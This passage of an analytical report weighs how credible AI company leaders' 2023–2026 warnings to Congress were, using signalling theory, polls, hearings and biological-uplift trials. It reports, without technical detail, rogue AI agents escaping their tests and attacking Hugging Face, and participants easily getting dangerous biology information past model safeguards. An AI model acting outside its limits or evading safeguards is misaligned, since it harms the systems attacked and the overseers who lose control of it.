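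Congress can also hear from independent academics, who have less to gain than builders but know less about unreleased models. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should drop the informed adviser instead. Dropping the loyal adviser probably helps because a lone adviser who exaggerates may push the decision further than even that adviser wants, while one of several advisers can exaggerate with less risk of this. This is a poor argument for hearing builders alone, because academics at the same hearing can challenge a builder's evidence as well as add their own.

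### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is serious, then hears a warning.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the risk is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Builder who loses from regulation | 60% | 5% | 75% |
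| Builder who gains from regulation | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Builder who is equally likely to be either | 75% | 32.5% | 37% |

The last column comes from counting warnings in 100 such hypothetical cases, of which 20 are serious. The neutral expert warns in 16 of the serious cases and raises 16 false alarms in the other 80, so half of the expert's warnings are right. The builder who loses from regulation warns in only 12 serious cases but raises just 4 false alarms. The builder who gains warns in 18 serious cases but raises 48 false alarms.

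A listener who hears a warning but can't tell which builder gave it should end up at 37%. The builder who gains warns about four times as often as the one who loses, so there is an 80% chance that the warning came from the one who gains. Averaging 27% and 75% equally would give about 51%, but that would treat the two builders as equally likely to have given the warning.

The most important number in the table is the 60% chance that the builder who gains would warn even if there were no danger. If it were 20%, the same warning would raise the listener's belief in the danger to 53%. Much of the disagreement between Amodei's critics and defenders is about this number, since the critics think he would say much the same if the danger were small.

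Agreement among builders adds less than one might expect. If two builders who both gain from regulation judge the risk separately and both warn, the listener's belief rises only to 36%. The rival executives who endorsed Amodei's September essay within nine hours weren't judging separately, so their support should have counted for even less. Confirmation from a neutral expert who hadn't simply relied on the builder's word would add much more, raising the listener's belief from 37% to 70%.

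### Costly signals and evidence that others can check

Builders can also try to show which kind of speaker they are. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how this might work among job applicants. Suppose some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a more productive worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so only the more productive workers get the education.

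A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what it implies, so not every expensive act is one. A chief executive who believes that AI is dangerous gets both a safety benefit and good publicity from delaying a model, while one who doesn't believe it gets only the publicity. The delay is evidence of that belief only if it costs more than the publicity is worth.

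In the worked example, a builder's sacrifices matter because they change the listener's view of the builder. If they persuade the listener, before the warning, that the builder is four times as likely to lose from regulation as to gain from it, the warning raises the listener's belief to 51% instead of 37%. But the sacrifices are evidence that the builder believes the warning, and a sincere builder can still be wrong about the danger.

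CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in a 2023 brief, which noted that companies' motives may differ from their home governments'. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for. Amodei's promise to the UN to slow down "as much as necessary" does badly on this test because Anthropic would be its own judge.

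A company can often make a warning more credible by showing its evidence than by making a sacrifice. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with older research in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Listeners in that setting can learn from what the speaker withholds. If a company wants people to be alarmed and can prove how dangerous its model is, it will publish its most alarming result, and listeners can assume that anything it withheld is less alarming.

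An audience can't assume the worst about a speaker who has a good reason to withhold details. Amodei was vague about the biosecurity study he described to senators in 2023 because the details were dangerous, so his vagueness alone was not a reason to discount it. Outside evaluators can help by examining such details and publishing only their conclusions.

Kartik studies the middle ground, where lying is possible but has consequences for the liar. Amodei's situation began to fit that description to some extent when Anthropic's shares started trading, because inventing a training delay could now mislead investors.

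### The two-audience problem

Investors hear the same warnings as legislators. A claim that a model could break into any computer network frightens a senator, but an investor may take it to mean that the company has built something very powerful.

Having two audiences can keep a speaker honest. Wolitzky describes a speaker who wants one listener to think a number is higher than it is and another to think it is lower. If the speaker has to address both in public, exaggerating helps with one listener but hurts with the other, so telling the truth may be the best option. AI warnings would work like this if investors were mainly afraid of lawsuits and regulation. But if investors take danger as a sign of capability, exaggerating helps with both governments and investors, so having two audiences no longer discourages it.

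Models that companies call too dangerous to release are the clearest case. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) points to an April TIME article about this trend. Worries about hacking and biological research had led developers to limit who could use Claude Mythos, GPT-Rosalind and other top models. A company that restricts a model gives up sales, but it also signals to banks and government agencies that the model is worth asking for.

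Critics at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Anthropic has built a "safety narrative that reinforces its market position," and that its red lines on military use cultivate a reputation for responsibility. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic's work on risk and regulation "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture."

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha responds to the suspicion that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position: "I don't buy it." Ojha sees him as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming, and praises him for taking opposing arguments seriously and conceding where he might be wrong. This is a weak reply, because a clever promoter would also concede a few points. Amodei's history is better evidence. He writes in his November essay that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before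 Anthropic was founded. That makes it unlikely that he invented the concern to sell Claude, though he could still be using a sincere belief to sell it.

The same essay describes a third audience, engineers looking for a job. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice there, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it sometimes works with customers and the media too.

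Amodei's strategy is a good way to spread safety practices, but the better it works, the less anyone can learn about a company's motives from those practices. If a practice brings in better engineers and more customers, a company that cares only about profit will adopt it too.

A legislator can partly avoid the two-audience problem by giving more weight to admissions that make a company look careless. A statement against interest harms the speaker if it is believed, and "our safeguards failed" fits that description much better than "our model is frighteningly good." Some admissions that make a company look careless also make its technology look impressive. OpenAI's July incident, for example, embarrassed the company and demonstrated how capable its agents were.

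### What the companies gave up

Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The earliest example is the first version of Claude. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its release by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. CSET's 2023 brief treated this as a real sacrifice, and it probably was, because another company's chatbot reached the public first. An insincere company would have had little reason to wait, since hardly anyone was watching Anthropic then and the delay earned it little publicity. The main reason for doubt is that the explanation comes from Anthropic, and a young company might also delay a product because it isn't ready.

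The most convincing recent act is Anthropic's decision to let in outside evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that under Amodei's plan they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. A company bluffing about its safety work would want to keep evaluators out, because they could discover the bluff and report it. Altman called the plan a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. His promise is weaker evidence, because OpenAI would have looked as though it had something to hide if it had refused after Anthropic committed itself.

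METR's review of Anthropic shows that even an evaluation can help a company's image. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. Its finding that Anthropic was speeding up supported Amodei's warning, but shareholders could easily have taken it as good news.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model until January is harder to judge. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much the delay meant. One asked whether it was "safety-washing," since Anthropic might just have finished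 the first stage of training for one set of models and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

The financial evidence is also inconclusive. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. If he had already decided on it, announcing it before the sale would have been a more expensive signal. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so any cost of the delay to Anthropic wasn't visible in the share price that day.

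Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This is probably better evidence than the delay, because it takes skilled people away from the work that keeps the company ahead, and more than 100 people would know if the report were false. Anthropic may recover some of what it gives up, because customers also want models that behave as intended.

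Anthropic's red lines on military use put government business at risk, including a Defense Department contract it won in July 2025. That risk is a reason to take the red lines seriously, even if they also improved the company's reputation. But the red lines are about what governments should be allowed to do with AI, and a company could hold to them without believing that AI might escape human control.

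OpenAI's main sacrifice was postponing its share offering. *AI #172*, an edition of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that the company had filed to go public in June. Waiting kept OpenAI from raising money on the stock market while it was paying for enormous data centres. But an insincere company might have waited too, because the July incident would have been awkward to explain to new shareholders and a postponed offering can still go ahead later. OpenAI also delayed the full release of a model that summer, but only after US officials had reached their own conclusions about it.

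Altman's claim at the UN that OpenAI had slowed down before is little use to legislators unless he says when, for how long and what the company gave up by doing so.

Both companies released new models in the week or so after calling for a slower pace, as ABC News pointed out, so neither gave up much in that time. The releases didn't break Amodei's word, because his essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." A finished model is also a poor target for a slowdown, since the company has already trained it. But holding the models back for a few weeks would have been the simplest way for the companies to show they meant what they said, and insincere companies would have released them too.

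January will be a better test of Anthropic. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. One LessWrong reader found it suspicious that the six-week delay would end around when the new Congress was seated. If Anthropic is still delaying after that, and its evaluators confirm it, the delay will be much harder to dismiss as a gesture.

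## Did lawmakers and the public find the warnings more credible?

Some lawmakers found the warnings more credible because they came from people building AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired both 2023 hearings, cited the witnesses' role in building it as a reason to take the danger seriously. It is less clear whether the public reacted the same way. By September 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans were worried that AI could threaten human survival, and about the same share had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. No study appears to have measured how much people's belief in the warnings depends on whether the speaker builds AI.

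### Experiments on AI warnings

Nobody seems to have published the cleanest test of this, which would show everyone the same warning but tell a random half that an AI company's chief executive wrote it and the other half that an academic did. Any difference in belief between the two groups would then be due to who they thought wrote it.

An experiment to test whether people find the warnings more credible would be cheap to run on the public but close to useless on Congress. Where opinion is about evenly split, a pollster needs nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more, and few members would agree to participate.

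The closest attempt is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). AI experts read a short passage, which survey software picked for them at random from four. Three were warnings:

- Stuart Russell, who testified beside Amodei in 2023, summarised the fear that AI will not do what people want.
- Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned mostly about other technologies.
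- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a vivid scenario set in the near future.

The fourth, used as a baseline, was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. This design can show whether some warnings work better than others, but not why. If Aschenbrenner's readers came away more worried than Russell's, the cause could be that he had worked at OpenAI or that he told a better story.

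Someone who doesn't build AI can change minds about its risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the subject of an event at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. After the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%.

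That is far above what most people would say, partly because people who go to a talk about a book with that title are not typical. The study also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors had a book to promote. The gap between newcomers and experts is still relevant because most legislators are closer to newcomers. A forceful first warning might move them no matter who gives it. If so, some of the alarm that followed the executives' testimony had little to do with their being executives.

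Surveys of legislators are scarce too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers local officials in 2022 and 2023. They were both hopeful and worried about AI, and their approval varied widely depending on how it was used. Few local officials have questioned Altman in person, as senators have, so their views are a poor guide to what senators thought of him.

### Surveys of trust

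Americans usually tell pollsters that they don't trust AI companies. Anthropic itself published one of the lowest results: only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people online for Anthropic in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

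Americans trust AI executives no more than they trust the executives' companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% said some, 29% said not so much, and 45% said none at all.

Yet 73% in the same poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% of respondents must have held both views. So distrust of Altman and Amodei doesn't stop many people from sharing their fears. It may even add to those fears, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people you don't trust. Some respondents may also have reasoned that if even the people selling AI admit it is dangerous, it must be. The poll can't separate these explanations,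 and it included no question about whether respondents believed the executives' warnings.

In almost every trust survey, pollsters ask whether people trust a company to use AI responsibly or to make decisions about it, so the results don't measure whether people consider its chief executive a believable witness. A tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes kill would be very believable, but few people would put that executive in charge of public health.

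Americans trust independent scientists more than AI executives to make decisions about AI, though how much more is unclear. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in late May. In the poll, 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make these decisions, the highest figure for any group. Only 13% trusted AI company chief executives "a lot," and 34% did not trust them at all. The announcement omits the share who trusted the executives "some," so the 54% and the 13% are not directly comparable, and the real gap is smaller than they suggest.

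Scientists may not have the same advantage with everyone. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties' supporters differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A committee that heard from professors instead of executives might therefore gain credibility with only some voters.

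The public also has limited trust in the government, which the executives are asking to step in. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. The average was 54%. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust, the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored −14 on using AI responsibly, which was better than the scores for large technology companies in general and the federal government.

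When the May poll asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company chief executive, and 40% weren't sure. People who used AI several times a day preferred the executive, by 44% to 34%. This may be because using the products makes people trust the companies, or because people who trust the companies use the products more.

Despite all this, 86% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll wanted to make companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The word "independent" may have increased support, since it implies that neither the companies nor the politicians would be in charge.

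### Did the warnings change public opinion?

Polls show little sign that the warnings of summer and early September 2026 turned people against AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the rogue-agent incidents and Amodei's call for a slowdown. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), views of AI improved from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in the first days of October. Some of that change could be noise, but if the warnings had persuaded the public, views of AI would more likely have worsened.

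Over a longer period, opinion worsened, but only to about where it was in 2023, the year Altman first testified. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good to society was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 39% is hard to compare with Quinnipiac's 53% because Gallup also let people answer that the harm and good were equal.

People can like a technology and still fear where it is going, so none of this rules out an effect on concern about survival. The 73% figure is a single measurement, so it can't show whether that concern changed. People were more worried about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone, by 52% to 33%, even after hearing about rogue agents for weeks. This suggests that the executives' newer warnings about losing control had persuaded people less than the older idea that bad people will use AI to do harm.

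### What Blumenthal heard in 2023

Blumenthal is the clearest case of a legislator who gave AI company leaders credit for speaking up. According to Hendrix, he praised Altman at the opening of the May hearing for being "very constructive" in pointing out AI's dangers along with its benefits, and said this was why the senators wanted him there. Blumenthal also called the prospect of AI misuse "scary," a word he said he had taken from Altman.

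This praise came before Altman had spoken at the hearing, so it was for his earlier public statements. It also shows how a company chief can benefit from talking frankly about risks, by being invited to help write the rules and perhaps avoiding the subpoena that denying the risks might bring.

By July, Blumenthal was using the companies' expertise as an argument. Bartz, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quotes his opening remarks: "The experts building these systems are warning of human extinction." The words "building these systems" strengthen his argument. But these too were opening remarks, made before Amodei testified, so Amodei's testimony can't have caused the alarm in them.

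Blumenthal repeated part of Amodei's argument. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) quotes him saying later in the hearing that the most severe biological dangers might be two years away or less, because of "the quantity of chips, the speed of chips, the effectiveness of algorithms." Amodei had based his forecast on the same three factors, in the same order. Amodei had said two to three years, though, so Blumenthal's version dropped some of the hedging. Blumenthal also attributed the two-year timeline to "a number of you," when the figure was Amodei's.

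Blumenthal also thanked the panel for "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers and said he had concluded that a regulatory agency was needed. The quotations lean towards alarm because the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI regulation, picked them. Bengio and Russell, two academics on the panel, were at least as alarmed as Amodei, so Blumenthal may have believed Amodei partly because they agreed with him.

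Hawley was also alarmed about AI, but he gave the companies no credit for candour and treated the people warning about it as part of the danger. He said he had no interest in the companies' profitability and wanted to protect workers and families from firms that "threaten to become a total law unto themselves."

### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei called for a slowdown, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at the company for four months and gave up his equity. He had spent a total of three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives."

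Coxon's claim was mostly about what his colleagues thought, and several of them confirmed it when they could have denied it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks said this could happen in the next few years. Although these statements don't show that the researchers are right, they are useful evidence about Amodei and Altman too. Researchers would be unlikely to believe talk of extinction that their own executives had invented as marketing.

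Congress responded quickly, and by 11 September dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Reuters' *AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the reaction broader than after earlier safety warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it drew in lawmakers who don't often join debates about AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Cruz, who usually opposes AI regulation, went on a daytime talk show and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks."

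It is tempting to conclude that an insider who quits persuades Congress better than a chief executive who stays. Coxon's sacrifice was real, with a stock market listing coming that might have made even a small grant of shares valuable. He also criticised his employer, which Amodei could hardly do as convincingly. But the two warnings differed in almost every way:

| | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
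| Date | 8 September | 12 September |
| Position | Departing researcher | Chief executive |
| What he gave up | His job and equity | Some control, by admitting outside evaluators |
| Main message | The companies are racing towards something that could kill everyone | AI is advancing too fast, so everyone should slow down |
| Mood in Congress beforehand | Worried about rogue agents | Already reacting to Coxon |

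The timing alone makes it unreliable to compare how credible lawmakers found Amodei and Coxon. The legislators most likely to be alarmed already were by the time Amodei spoke, so he would have looked less persuasive even if he was just as believable. He also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him," so a senator would then have had trouble saying which man had been convincing.

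Publicity is another explanation. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Members of Congress may feel obliged to comment on something so widely read, whether or not its author gave up a job. With the midterm elections eight weeks away, Democrats also had a reason to point out that the Republican leadership was doing nothing.

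### Rogue agents as the rival explanation

The rogue-agent incidents of that summer probably did more than any speaker to make the warnings credible, and senators were investigating before they had time to consider Coxon's posts. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes a letter that Hawley sent to Altman on 9 September. In it, Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the attack on Hugging Face, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it detected rogue behaviour, and asked 16 detailed questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Hawley wasn't the only senator demanding answers that week.

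*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on a bill to test AI systems. They wrote that attacks by swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to wreak havoc on the country's cyber infrastructure. The two senators had questioned Altman and Amodei in person, under oath, three years earlier. That should have made them the members of Congress most likely to be persuaded by AI builders, yet they credited the attacks. They also wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

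Earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic employees had drawn a weaker response, so being an insider wasn't enough by itself to draw a strong one. The difference by September was that agents had escaped from their tests and Coxon's posts had spread further.

Other things were happening at the same time. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while," so Cruz's talk of a bill with him owed little to Coxon. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Sanders had arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers, none of whom ran an AI company: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face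 attack.

A resignation may matter mainly because it gives legislators an occasion to act on existing worries. In November, Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading AI companies, and top Democrats again responded by demanding new restrictions, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

The chief executives gave legislators political cover. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained in September that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated" and that the House speaker still didn't care. This argument works even for people who think Altman is exaggerating. Opponents of regulation usually say it will hurt the industry, which is harder to argue when the industry is asking to be regulated.

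### Lawmakers who were not persuaded

Neither man persuaded the most powerful Republicans. The day after Amodei's essay, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation." That Monday, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Trump's post began by asking when in the history of business anyone had seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could bankrupt them. He seems to have concluded that something so odd must be a trick rather than a sign of sincerity. His former adviser David Sacks also distrusted the companies, but because he thought the rules would help them. The two men can't both be right about who would gain, and a chief executive could do little to satisfy both.

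Some Democrats had doubts as well. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Coxon's decision to give up a job and shares made no difference to this lawmaker, who objected to his claim and not to his motives.

Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei on 5 October, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, asking how he could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that "your product could ultimately lead to their extinction" (Stan, 2026, *Panic-inducing*). Moreno cited Coxon, Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and Amodei's own 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." He concluded that Amodei's instinct was "to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse." SI stands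 for "super intelligence," the administration's new name for AI.

Moreno found a tension that is uncomfortable for Anthropic, but a company that sells shares is supposed to tell buyers about the risks. He would have had a stronger case if Amodei had given investors a lower estimate than he gave senators. As Stan describes the letter, Moreno also objected more to the effect of the warnings than to their accuracy. He complained that they caused panic and didn't explain how AI could defend Americans against the same threats. If he thought the 25% figure was false, he could have asked how Amodei arrived at it.

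## Have the warnings proved accurate?

The warnings about losing control of AI have come true in a mild form. Amodei's biological forecast was partly right. By mid-2026, models could supply much of the specialist knowledge he was worried about, but nobody had shown that they could help a beginner complete the laboratory work. Altman's warnings about elections and jobs were too vague to judge with any confidence.

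| Warning from 2023 | What would make it right | What would make it wrong | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: in two to three years, models without safeguards might supply every missing step of a biological attack | Novices with such a model succeed at work they would otherwise fail | Large trials of the newest models find little or no help | Partly right: a lot of help on paper, little in the one large laboratory trial |
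| Altman: models could manipulate voters | AI persuasion measurably shifts votes in a real election | Campaigns use it widely and votes don't shift | Unresolved |
| Altman: AI will automate some jobs away, and better ones will follow | Jobs disappear because of AI, and the people who lost them find better work | Exposed jobs survive, or displaced workers end up worse off | Unresolved |
| Both: models might escape human control | Models act outside their limits on real systems | Agents grow more capable and stay within their limits | Right in a mild form |

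### The biological forecast

On 25 July 2023, Amodei wrote that extrapolating to the systems expected "in 2-3 years" (July 2025 to July 2026) suggested "a substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, AI would be able to supply "all the missing pieces." The missing pieces were the specialist steps in making a biological weapon.

Amodei forecast what models would be able to do, not the number of attacks, so the fairest test is whether models without safeguards could, by July 2026, do what he described.

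Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, two months before the window opened. It released Claude Opus 4 with filters that scan questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed this protection. That September, its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explained that the model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic science education who tried to develop such weapons.

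OpenAI similarly applied extra safeguards in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It required these safeguards for any model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product had reached this threshold, but one of its researchers told Fortune (2025) that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible."

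These decisions are weaker evidence for the forecast than they might seem. A company may be unable to rule out a danger because its model is dangerous, or because its tests are too easy to show whether it is. Both companies were open about this, and adding safeguards was reasonable in either case.

By June 2026, a month before the window closed, Anthropic had gone further and decided to treat its new model, Claude Mythos 5, as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had this ability, but said the model could save even experts substantial time. OpenAI also remained cautious, and in August it put its updated GPT-5.6 models in the same high-risk category for biology as ChatGPT agent.

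### Trials with and without AI help

Casagrande pointed out in 2023 that nobody had run a large enough trial comparing people with a model to people with only the internet. Several groups have since tried to run one.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and the other with 30 experts using Anthropic's Claude 3. Neither found a significant benefit.

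The results of tests on written plans changed with the next generation of models. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside biodefence experts graded the plans. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet, and made far fewer critical mistakes. The groups were small, though, and a plan that scores well may still fail in practice.

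Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. One weakness is that ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it, rather than being randomly assigned.

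The only large laboratory trial had very different results. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

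In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the internet-only group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 | Basic laboratory work | No evidence of help |
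| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan | 2.53 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% without AI |

The laboratory result doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate disadvantage to 2.6 times as likely.

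Even so, the trial is a real problem for Amodei's forecast. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anyone who inferred from such scores that a beginner with o3 could do a virologist's work would have been badly wrong. Amodei's 2023 argument relied on a similar inference from a model's answers to what an attacker could do.

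The trial's main limitation is that it ran from June to August 2025, so it tested the models available at the start of the period Amodei's warning covered. No comparable trial appears to have tested the much stronger models available at the end of that period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, still described the evidence on laboratory work as mixed.

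Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 fill part of this gap. In one exercise, done only on paper, pairs of biologists and AI specialists designed a defence for a crop against a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs whose biologist had no background in plant disease beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. This is close to what Amodei meant by supplying missing expertise, although the biologists were not novices.

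In another exercise, five teams that each included a biologist with a doctorate planned a hypothetical attack with the model's help. Every plan still had critical gaps. The exercise was about novel weapons, a harder task than Amodei's forecast required, so it can't settle whether the forecast was right. But it doesn't support the idea that models could fill in "all the missing pieces" by June 2026.

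### Has an attack become more likely?

A model that can help an attacker raises the risk of an attack only if someone wants to carry one out, can get the materials and can't easily get the same help elsewhere. No large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters," who have a record of accurate predictions, to predict the laboratory trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. If independent specialists overestimated AI's usefulness this badly, Amodei's similar mistake in 2023 is poor evidence that he was exaggerating for commercial reasons.

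The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. So they expected better laboratory skills to increase the risk, but by much less than the skills improved.

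Safeguards make the real risk even harder to judge. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, so most were using models without Anthropic's newer filters. The finding shows that ordinary safeguards were weak in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the stronger ones.

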